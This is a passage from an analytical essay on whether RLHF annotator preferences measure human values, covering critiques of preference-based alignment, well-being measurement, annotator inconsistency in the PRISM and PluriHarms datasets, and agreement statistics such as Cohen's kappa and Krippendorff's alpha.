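The third assumption is that an AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences. Preferences change as people learn and reflect, and they adapt to what is available. A girl whose family never let her go to school may stop wanting to go, and an assistant that satisfied her preferences would then leave her without an education.

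The last assumption extends this to many people, whose preferences the system should combine and satisfy. A theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives this some mathematical support. If everyone obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and shares the same beliefs, and the system also obeys the axioms and prefers whatever everybody prefers, then it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. It also doesn't guarantee that the data measures the right thing. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may give a fair estimate of enjoyment, but it doesn't show whether the model should generate the stories, and one might want to give the copyright holders a veto.

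Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards suited to its social role, rather than match and combine people's preferences. The people affected should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to help harm others. It should also recognise that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, so a good companion might remind Ben that he had wanted to stop.

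They think that RLHF already does something like this under a misleading description. Annotators usually judge how good an answer is as an answer of some kind, for example how well it follows instructions, much as one judges a knife by how well it cuts. They aren't judging what would be best for themselves or for the world. On this reading, InstructGPT's wins against GPT-3 show how well its answers met a standard, as the contractors understood it. This is a sensible description of the data, but it leaves open which standard the contractors had in mind.

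### How much of the field relies on preferences

Smart and colleagues took this critique as one starting point for their review of alignment research. They chose four highly cited papers, including those that introduced InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the review's authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, including whether it defines value and whether it treats values as revealed preferences or as principles. They could also answer "not applicable".

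By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences in place of values, and only 9% base values on principles. Most of the papers (91%) don't say whose values they mean.

How far to trust these figures depends on how often the coders agreed. The review reports average agreement of about 85%, but the rates in its table average about 70%. Coders agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value. Two people answering at random, each saying "no" for 79% of papers, would agree about 67% of the time, so the coding was only a little better than chance. Agreement was further above chance on whether a paper relies on preferences or principles, at 86% compared with roughly 69%. Coders agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin, which is close to chance, so there is little reason to trust the finding that just 3% of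 papers offer a thick account.

The choice of papers also favours the result. The four starting papers are landmarks of preference-based training, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences. A sample that started from work on machine ethics might look very different. The reviewers, who were critics of the practice, wrote the questions and did the coding themselves. They acknowledge that their survey isn't objective and that the questions are hard to reduce to three possible answers. The review is reasonable evidence that influential research on RLHF often substitutes preferences for values without defending the step, but a count of papers can't show whether the step is justified.

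### Goods that share no scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Drawing on the philosophers Ruth Chang and Elizabeth Anderson, they argue that people sometimes can't rank such options because the goods are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures both.

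This differs from finding the options equally good. If they were equal, a slightly better flat in the second country should settle the choice. Someone who still couldn't choose would have what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap, in which neither option is better but they aren't equal either.

Suppose annotators see two answers to this person's request for advice, one recommending staying and the other leaving. The annotators can't rank them, but the form requires a choice, and they split evenly. A reward model will give the two answers the same score, just as it would if everybody thought them equally good. The equal scores don't reflect any judgment the annotators made about how the answers compare.

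Further comparisons might expose the problem. Suppose a developer fixes a clumsy sentence in Answer A, and annotators pick the improved version over the original 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then scores the improved version about 2.2 points above the original. Since the original and B have equal scores, the model predicts that annotators will also pick the improved version over B 90% of the time. But if annotators can't rank freedom against security, they will probably still split about evenly between the improved version and B, and no set of scores will fit all three results.

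That pattern would not prove that the goods are incommensurable. Annotators might not notice a clumsy sentence when the two answers differ so much in substance, or they might have a ranking they haven't worked out yet. A form with separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't compare these" would provide more direct evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2023) as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete.

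The objection has limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people usually know how to trade off quality against cost when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip, and a single score can work well in such cases. An assistant also has to respond when the choice is hard, and even a neutral list of options puts one first. But its developer can choose the order for practical reasons, without claiming that people value the first option more.

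### Measures that pass the tests and may miss well-being

Researchers who want value measures validated like psychological tests may agree that raw choices aren't enough and propose a validated measure of what is good for people instead. Psychologists already have several well-being questionnaires. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) argue in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* that such a measure can pass the usual statistical tests and still be wrong.

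One of their examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people how much they agree with five statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". When Ed Diener and colleagues introduced it in 1985, they found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in people's answers, which suggested that the five items measured the same thing. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores correlated 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active and interested in learning they were. Psychologists consider that correlation adequate, but it supports the scale as a measure of well-being only for someone who already thinks that being active makes old age better.

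Alexandrova and Haybron then ask us to imagine two measures that correlate with money, relationships, health and work. One correlates more strongly with money, and the other with relationships. Both would probably count as valid, because almost any such pattern fits something people already believe about well-being.

A similar dispute has arisen over real measures of well-being. Some questionnaires ask people to evaluate their lives, and others ask how they have been feeling. In 2012, John Helliwell, Richard Layard and Jeffrey Sachs favoured life evaluations, partly because they are more closely related to income and good government. But Diener and colleagues found in 2010 that feelings are more closely related to whether people were treated with respect, had friends to count on and chose how to spend their time. Someone who believes that well-being consists of pleasure could say that feelings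 are the right measure and that income matters less than economists think. The correlations can't settle this dispute, because people disagree about which correlations a good measure should have.

An AI companion could put users in a better mood each evening but lead them to rate their lives lower. Whether it is good for them depends on which measure of well-being is right, which is partly an ethical question.

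Alexandrova and Haybron think that construct validation is sound in principle, but they object that psychologists ignore or overrule philosophical arguments about well-being, which are also relevant evidence. Wallach and colleagues' scheme already has a place for these arguments because it requires researchers to write an explicit definition before they build an instrument, though they could do this without defending the definition.

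Philosophers disagree about whether data can help with that defence. In *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, Lange and Grünbaum (2023) argue that construct validation can reassure a sceptic only if theories of well-being can be revised in the light of data. Many moral philosophers think they can't be. On their view, no pattern of correlations could show that well-being is or isn't pleasure, so validation can't show that a questionnaire measures well-being.

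Alexandrova is more optimistic about narrower claims. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, she gives the example of unaccompanied refugee children in Europe. They differ, but nearly all need safety, food and care, and children without these are measurably badly off. Hardly anyone would dispute the ethical assumption in this case. Alexandrova (2018) proposes three rules for measures that depend on values: state the assumptions about values openly, check whether they hold up despite disagreements, and consult the people concerned. Under these rules, the makers of the companion would have to say that they count a better mood as a benefit, check whether their conclusion holds under other views of well-being, and ask users what they think.

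### What people would prefer if they knew more

Defenders of preferences can answer many of these cases well by counting only the preferences a person would have with better information and more time to think. Philosophers call these informed or idealised preferences. The annotator who picked the wrong dose of paracetamol by mistake would have picked the right one if they had known it. Ben would prefer to stop if he could think about it calmly. This account keeps the person's own ranking as the standard while excluding errors and compulsions.

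Other choices can be evidence of such preferences. For example, Ben might pay for an app that locks his phone at eleven and then override it at midnight. The company has two conflicting choices and must decide which one counts. Most people would trust the earlier choice, because Ben made it calmly and made the later one under a compulsion he was trying to resist. Edelman and colleagues point out that this judgment relies on something outside the record of preferences. Economists who exclude choices made under addiction or correct preferences for mistakes have to decide what counts as an addiction or a mistake.

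Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that idealised preferences work when people change their minds because they have learned something, but think the account fails when people's values change. Suppose a banker becomes a monk, and each version of him would reject the other's life even with full information. Full information therefore doesn't settle which version's preferences an assistant should have served.

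These objections show that idealised preferences depend on ethical judgments, but so does every alternative. Someone can accept this and still think that a person's own informed ranking is a better guide than a researcher's view of how people should live. The greater difficulty is that researchers can't observe what somebody would choose with full information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues face the same difficulty with social norms. They suggest using the standards people would agree on where people have not yet agreed on standards for a system, and nobody can observe those either.

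### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues conclude that researchers should state their assumptions about values openly and build them into the way they represent values. They don't think written principles are enough. An assistant told to "be helpful" may get a request for the answers to a take-home exam, and the principle doesn't settle whether to help the student pass or help them learn. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have. They describe four ways to do this:

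- Limit what a value can be about. A value might have to be part of living well, which would include friendship but exclude getting rich as a means to something else.
- Connect it to what people do. A norm might have to be one that a community really accepts, and a value one that somebody has used to justify an action.
- Test its general usefulness. Honesty, for example, tends to be useful to different people in many situations.
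- Require it to improve on another value. Respect for the listener may be an improvement on both honesty and tact if it explains when each should come first.

The paper's main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, one of its core contributors, had developed with colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people first gave answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection said they would pay attention to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors and relate the choice to her own faith. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation. A program combines these judgments into a network and identifies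 the values that people consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people would accept the method, which matters if the aim is a legitimate decision, but weaker evidence that the interviews revealed what people value. The person who began with the Bible may have discovered a deeper concern or adopted a gentler answer that the interviewer made easy to give. Edelman and colleagues raise the same worry about systems that learn values from long conversations, where it is hard to tell whether users really want something or merely accepted a suggestion.

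The method also depends on a contestable definition of values. It removes slogans and appeals to ideology because its designers don't regard these as values. But a devout person may sincerely value obedience to scripture, and if the method replaces that with an interest in mentors, it changes their answer.

Thick models therefore need the same kinds of evidence as any other measure. Researchers could interview people again a month later, with a different interviewer, and see whether the same values emerge. They could test whether those values predict the advice people endorse in new cases better than a simple ranking of answers does. They could also check that the results don't just reflect people's wish to sound reasonable. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical and list as an open question whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI system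 as users would want.

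## Do annotators' answers express stable preferences?

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a user who is wondering whether to leave a secure job. They pick the blunt answer on Monday but would have picked the gentle one on Tuesday. They may have had no preference until they had to choose. If so, there was no preference for a numerical scale to represent, and averaging the answers of a thousand such annotators doesn't measure one either.

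The four views require different amounts of stability. If choices are to measure value, they must reflect a stable ranking, or at least stable odds of choosing each option. Researchers who validate labels as they would psychological tests would see the annotator's change as poor reliability, which limits what the label can be evidence for. On Coyne's account, stability matters less if annotators have the authority to decide, just as a juror needn't have an opinion before the trial begins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to construct their preferences, and would ask whether this annotator did so from values and reasons or from something accidental, such as the wording of the form.

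### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which researchers had asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. In 1964 he reported that many people's answers to such questions changed almost at random. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have resembled their 1958 answers more than their 1960 ones. On the power and housing question, the 1956 answers resembled both about equally.

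Converse explained this by supposing that there were two groups of people. One held a firm opinion and repeated it every time, and the other answered as if tossing a coin. Suppose 20% of people are in the first group and the question has two possible answers. Then 60% of people, the firm 20% plus half of the other 80%, will give the same answer in any two interviews, however far apart the interviews are.

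Researchers call the second group's answers non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion on the question. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1975 Christopher Achen offered a different explanation from Converse's, arguing that most people had stable opinions and that vague questions had measured them badly.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked about them. Participants chose between pairs of gambles with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants later named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier gamble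 every time they had chosen the safer one.

People sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected, a pattern called preference reversal. A common explanation is that people attend mainly to the odds when they choose and to the size of the prize when they name a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic found this pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. An annotator might likewise pick answer A over answer B but give B the higher mark out of 100, and a developer who collected only one kind of response would not see the reversal.

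In a 1981 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave two groups the same choice in different words. Both groups read about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In the first group, 72% chose saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In the second, only 22% chose 400 certain deaths over a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment shows that framing affected the groups' choices but doesn't show which individuals would have switched.

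Psychologists describe such answers as constructed preferences, which people form from whatever the question brings to mind as they answer. The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of public opinion in 1992, arguing that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from the ones that happen to be on their minds. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference therefore carries some information about what a person cares about, though it may change if the question is reworded.

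### Inconsistent ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that both problems are common in the data used to train AI systems. Most preference datasets can't be used to test this, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. The team therefore looked for accidental repeats and near-repeats in two datasets that record ratings.

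In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to imagine that an assistant had helped with each of 150 requests and to rate the harm from 0 to 100.

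Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of similar items that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the request, the answer and the model were identical. The team sorted these cases by what it thought had gone wrong.

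| Class | Cases | An example, with the scores one person gave |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the answer | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

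PluriHarms examined the effect of wording on ratings. Its team judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent, yet 17% of the ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

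The team also reports that, for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. It concludes that developers often treat noise as a signal of human values. The abstract on the conference's website, under the title *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, only raises the question of whether they may be doing so.

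### What the inconsistent ratings show

The team classified only cases it had selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% figure does not estimate the share of all annotations that are non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the team classed none of those as non-attitudes, so the figure does not show that annotators lack opinions about values either. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, or factual questions. The person who gave "Hello" three different scores probably accounts for three of the 25, since each pair of scores counts as a case.

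The classes also rest on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference someone might have about the content. They then reported that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes, which follows largely from that definition. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

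Participants may have seen some of the repeated answers at the same time. After the first exchange of a PRISM conversation, they saw two answers from the same model together, and these could be identical. One participant gave scores of 91 and 50 to the same reply to "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", a sentence hardly anyone would type in two separate conversations. If both copies were on the screen, the participant may have thought the form required different scores. That would still be a problem with the data, but it wouldn't show that the participant's opinion changed over time.

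A person's ratings can also change while their choice between answers stays the same. Kirk and colleagues didn't show participants the slider's numbers, and they accept that this kind of scale adds noise within each person's ratings. Someone who rates an answer 63 one day and 85 the next might still prefer it to the alternative on both days. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, so these figures don't show how often the training data would have changed.

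The PluriHarms figure has a different weakness. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the requests differ in ways the team thought should matter. For example, one request asks for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the other asks for a description of the cat's injuries and decline over several days. An annotator who scores the second request much higher is judging sensibly. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings are correct responses of this kind, according to the definitions in the paper's appendix.

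Even the three pairs that one researcher judged equivalent are open to dispute. Annotators rated the first reactor request 80 on average and the second 65, perhaps because increasing a reactor's power sounds more like a legitimate aim. Li and colleagues had generated their prompts as graded versions of the same request, from benign to harmful, so similarly worded prompts could differ in harm by design. And since nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, we can't tell how much of the 17% comes from wording and how much from the ordinary variation in repeated ratings of an identical prompt.

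In the PRISM result, 20% of 683 similar pairs were inconsistent, but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 55% of 43,933 pairs were. They don't explain the difference. The larger pool may include different answers to the same request, which people have good reason to rate differently.

### Are stricter annotators more consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency doesn't average out, because it biases harm ratings downward. When they split the PluriHarms annotators in half by consistency, the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

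This analysis measured inconsistency differently. For each annotator, the team grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm, and calculated the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the person's ratings within each theme. The team then divided each theme's variance by the variance of random sets of the same person's ratings. They counted a ratio well below 1 as consistent and a ratio near 1 as no better than random.

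But the requests within a theme differ, so stable annotators can get very different ratios. Suppose Ruth and Sam rate five requests about self-harm and would give the same scores again a month later. Ruth is strict and gives 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100. Sam gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variance is 14 for Ruth and 800 for Sam. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 800, Ruth's ratio is about 0.02 and Sam's is 1. Sam appears to have answered at random, although he is as stable as Ruth and draws finer distinctions.

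Ruth's scores have little room to vary because they are close to the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's own baseline helps when someone rates everything near 100, because their baseline is also low. It doesn't help when an annotator, like Ruth, rates one dangerous theme near the top and spreads other ratings more widely. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, so a careful annotator should often give different scores within a theme. Some of the link between strictness and consistency could therefore appear even if every annotator's preferences were stable. Researchers could measure how much by having annotators rate the same requests again.

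The 18.6% figure depends on the same ratio. The team repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict, using 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the effects of removing each half in turn.

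Removing 50 annotators at random would also reverse some verdicts, particularly for requests with an average score near 50. The team doesn't report results for random removal, so it is unclear how many of the 17 changes are related to consistency.

### Lapses of attention and weak preferences

The ratings may be inconsistent simply because annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases sensibly. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed such checks, and the remaining 100 rated three plainly harmful requests 92 on average and three harmless ones 7. But a person can pass three checks and still misread a few of 150 requests. A score of 0 for sabotaging a reactor looks more like a mistake than a preference constructed from the wording.

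Random utility models, which include the Bradley-Terry model, offer another explanation. In these models, a person who picks A over B 75% of the time has a real but weak preference for A, and their changes of answer are part of what the model measures. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to read a constructed preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object that such models don't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from a choice that depends on wording.

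The objection is sound when each person answers only once. If 75% of annotators pick A over B, at least three different populations could have produced that result.

| Population | Share picking A | Share giving the same answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it 75% of the time | 75% | 62.5% |
| Half always pick A, and half toss a coin | 75% | 75% |
| Three quarters always pick A, and one quarter always pick B | 75% | 100% |

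The Bradley-Terry model gives A the same lead of 1.1 points in all three populations, but they support quite different claims about what people value. In the first, everyone mildly prefers A. In the second, half the people have no preference, and in the third, a quarter firmly prefer the other option. Asking everyone the same question again would distinguish the populations, and a developer could then fit a richer random utility model. The difficulty therefore comes more from the lack of repeated answers than from the models.

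*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questioned whether methods that learn moral preferences from choices can assume stable answers. In a larger study of who should get a scarce kidney, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues deliberately repeated some questions. Participants made 60 choices per session, each between two imaginary patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list and number of children. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the features and patients in random order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The team analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

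On average, participants departed from their own more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Someone who answered by tossing a coin on six occasions would do so about 34% of the time. Participants were most stable when nearly all the features favoured one patient, and less stable when the features conflicted. Coin-tossers would be as unstable on the easy choices as on the hard ones, so few participants can have been answering at random throughout. The pattern fits random utility better, although some participants may have had no view on the hard cases.

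Haste doesn't explain the changes well either, since people who took longer to answer tended to give less stable answers. The team also fitted a separate model to each session's choices, and these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, so random variation around a fixed preference doesn't fully explain the changes. Some participants seem to have changed how they decided, for instance by considering fewer features. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would then have to choose between the earlier and later preferences, and that this choice depends on whether the person had reflected or merely become tired.

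This is better evidence about moral choices than the PRISM repeats, but it comes from a narrow task. Participants compared short lists of features, whereas annotators compare passages of text that may differ in many ways. About two thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and the people who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

### Four checks on consistency

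Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four ways to test whether an annotator's answers express a preference. Each involves either changing something that shouldn't affect the answer or asking about the same value in a different case.

| Check | What researchers do | What a changed answer suggests | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Show the same comparison again later | No preference, or a weak one | The annotator has thought about it more |
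| Reworded items | Make the same request in different words | A preference constructed from the wording | The new words changed the meaning |
| Reversed order | Swap the positions of the two answers | A habit of picking one side, or little effort | A weak preference that varies anyway |
| Related items | Ask about the same value in several cases | No settled position on that value | The annotator sees a relevant difference between the cases |

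Repeating items unchanged provides a baseline for the checks on wording and order. If annotators change 15% of their choices when an item is repeated unchanged and 18% when the two responses swap places, order has little effect. Without the 15% baseline, all 18% might look like an order effect.

Having annotators repeat some items adds little to the cost of a dataset. In the team's example, five people make 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, and repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. The team suggests at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. That is enough to find someone who answers at random on everything, but not for finer judgments. If an annotator gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, a range that includes both someone who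 answers by tossing a coin and someone fairly stable. Small numbers of repeats would be safer for assessing a whole dataset than for deciding whom to dismiss.

Passing all the checks would show that an annotator's answers are reliable, but they might still not be valid. For example, an annotator who reads "helpful" in an unusual way could pass every check.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

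To find out how common non-attitudes are, researchers would need to plan repeat judgments in a large dataset of ordinary assistant answers, including answers about contested values. They should ask for choices as well as ratings, and leave days or weeks between repeats. Several people who haven't seen the ratings should judge whether reworded requests mean the same thing. If annotators' choices about values proved roughly as stable as their choices about factual accuracy, it would be hard to defend the claim that these failures are especially common for value judgments.

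Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent answers improves a reward model. A developer could test this by training one model on the answers that pass the checks and another on a random selection of the same size. The sizes need to match because discarding answers, even noisy ones, can make a model worse.

A fairer comparison would test both models on choices made with more time to think by a broad group of people, including those who failed the checks. A model trained on consistent annotators will probably predict consistent annotators well, but that is weak evidence that it has learned what everyone else prefers. If stricter people are more consistent, removing the less consistent annotators would make the reward model stricter, which would change whose preferences it represents as well as how much noise it contains.

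## What does disagreement between annotators show?

Suppose a user's father has just learned that he has heart failure, and the user asks an assistant what to expect. Answer A explains how the disease usually develops and gives survival rates. Answer B offers sympathy, describes the next few weeks and suggests asking the doctor about the longer term. Of 100 annotators, 60 say A is more helpful and 40 say B is.

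Some of the 40 may have made an error, such as clicking the wrong button or thinking that A's correct figures were wrong. Others may have read the question differently, taking "helpful" to mean kind when most people took it to mean informative. The rest may have understood the question as the majority did but disagreed because they think nobody should be told a parent's survival rates unless they ask.

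Training annotators and hiring better-qualified ones reduces errors, and a majority vote removes many of those that remain. If annotators interpret the question differently, the developer should rewrite it or ask about information and kindness separately. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help, because they would interpret it in the same mix of ways. If annotators disagree because their values differ, nothing is wrong with the data. The developer should report the split and then decide how the assistant should respond to it, for example by asking users how much they want to know.

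A developer who mistakes one source of disagreement for another will make a false claim about people's values. If they treat a difference in values as error, they will take a majority vote and claim that people want survival rates, although many object to them. If they treat errors as values, they will claim that 40% object, when half of those people may have misclicked. Ghafouri and colleagues warn against mistaking different readings for different values. A developer who did so might build one assistant for people who value information and another for people who value kindness, when everybody wanted both.

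### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Developers often summarise agreement between annotators as a percentage, which can mislead when one label is much more common than the other.

| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: safe | 165 | 15 |
| First annotator: unsafe | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But each calls 90% of the answers safe, so they would agree often even if they labelled at random in those proportions. Both would say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82% agreement by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

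kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is low here because when one annotator calls an answer unsafe, the other does so only 5 times out of 20.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both annotators had called half the answers safe and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. A lower kappa in a dataset of mostly safe answers therefore doesn't show that its annotators were more careless.

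Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels and also works for numerical ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the average difference between two labels of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the example these are 15% and about 18%, so alpha is also about 0.17. For ratings, researchers usually square the differences, so a 20-point difference counts four times as much as a 10-point difference.

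Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8 for most purposes. But as Coyne points out, agreement measures like alpha don't suit annotators meant to represent public opinion. If the public splits 60 to 40 on every item in a survey, two people agree no more often than chance predicts, so kappa and alpha are both about zero. Yet a random sample of 1,000 people would estimate the 60% to within about three percentage points.

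### Agreement without shared values

High agreement can also be misleading evidence. Annotators may agree because they followed detailed guidelines on what to say, because they share a bias, or because the answers they choose between don't involve anything they disagree about.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If annotators are given two secular answers to compare, religious and secular annotators may agree on which is better written, and the data won't show that they prefer different kinds of answer.

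The team found that this problem is common. It drew sets of four answers to everyday requests from each of 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the values they expressed. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. When the team instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

Two annotators can also give the same label for different reasons. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people 16 questions about each chatbot conversation, on topics such as dangerous content, unfair bias, misinformation and politics. They counted a person's verdict as "unsafe" if any answer was yes. Someone worried about a false medical claim and someone who objected to a political opinion would therefore agree that a conversation was unsafe, even if neither shared the other's concern.

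### When "helpful" means different things

An item has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the construct it measures have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A maths question about cricket scores can violate this condition, because pupils who don't know cricket may get it wrong more often than pupils who know cricket and are equally good at maths.

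The word "helpful" can cause the same problem, because some annotators may read it as informative, others as kind and others as practical. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks won't reveal these different readings.

Psychologists test for differential item functioning by matching people from different groups on their overall scores and checking whether the matched people still answer a particular item differently. Suppose annotators in two countries judge the same 20 answers, and researchers compare those who called 12 of them helpful. If 80% of these annotators in one country, but only 45% in the other, call one curt but accurate answer helpful, annotators in the two countries may be using the word "helpful" differently.

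This test can miss a difference that affects every item, because that difference would also affect the overall scores used to match annotators. It also misses differences within a country unless researchers know how to divide the annotators. It can't show why matched annotators differ. They may define "helpful" differently, or agree on its meaning but disagree about whether curtness matters.

Interviews can help separate these explanations. An interviewer asks annotators to put the question in their own words and describe what they looked for in each answer. If one person says they were checking facts and another says they were imagining how the user would feel, they probably answered different questions. But people sometimes invent reasons afterwards, so researchers should treat what they say as a hypothesis to test.

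### Who disagrees, and about what

Several projects have kept each annotator's answers separate instead of merging them into one verdict, so researchers can study who disagrees about what.

| Project | People | What they judged | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries | Answers in their own conversations with 21 models | Usually 1 |
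| DICES, by Aroyo and colleagues, first set | 104 people in the United States, after exclusions | 350 conversations in which somebody tried to provoke a chatbot | 104 |
| DICES, second set | 160 people in the United States and India, after exclusions | 990 conversations of the same kind | 60 to 70 |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 people in national samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Four answers to each of 20 everyday requests | About 5,000 |
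| PluriHarms, by Li and colleagues | 100 people recruited online | 150 requests to an assistant | 100 |

In PRISM, the models' ranking depended on who gave the ratings and what they had talked about. Meta's Llama 7B fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly when participants could discuss anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. But participants mostly wrote their own requests, so differences between people are mixed up with differences between requests. Small samples also affect the ranking, since the top ten models changed places a good deal from one random group of 100 people to another.

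Kirk and colleagues also report that no model won a majority. The best model for Americans had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others picked at random. They conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That may be right, but the 45% figure is weak evidence for it. With four answers to choose from, chance would give 25%, and a model can fall short of 50% because its answers vary in quality or because people rate them inconsistently. Someone who prefers another model's answer may also be satisfied with this one.

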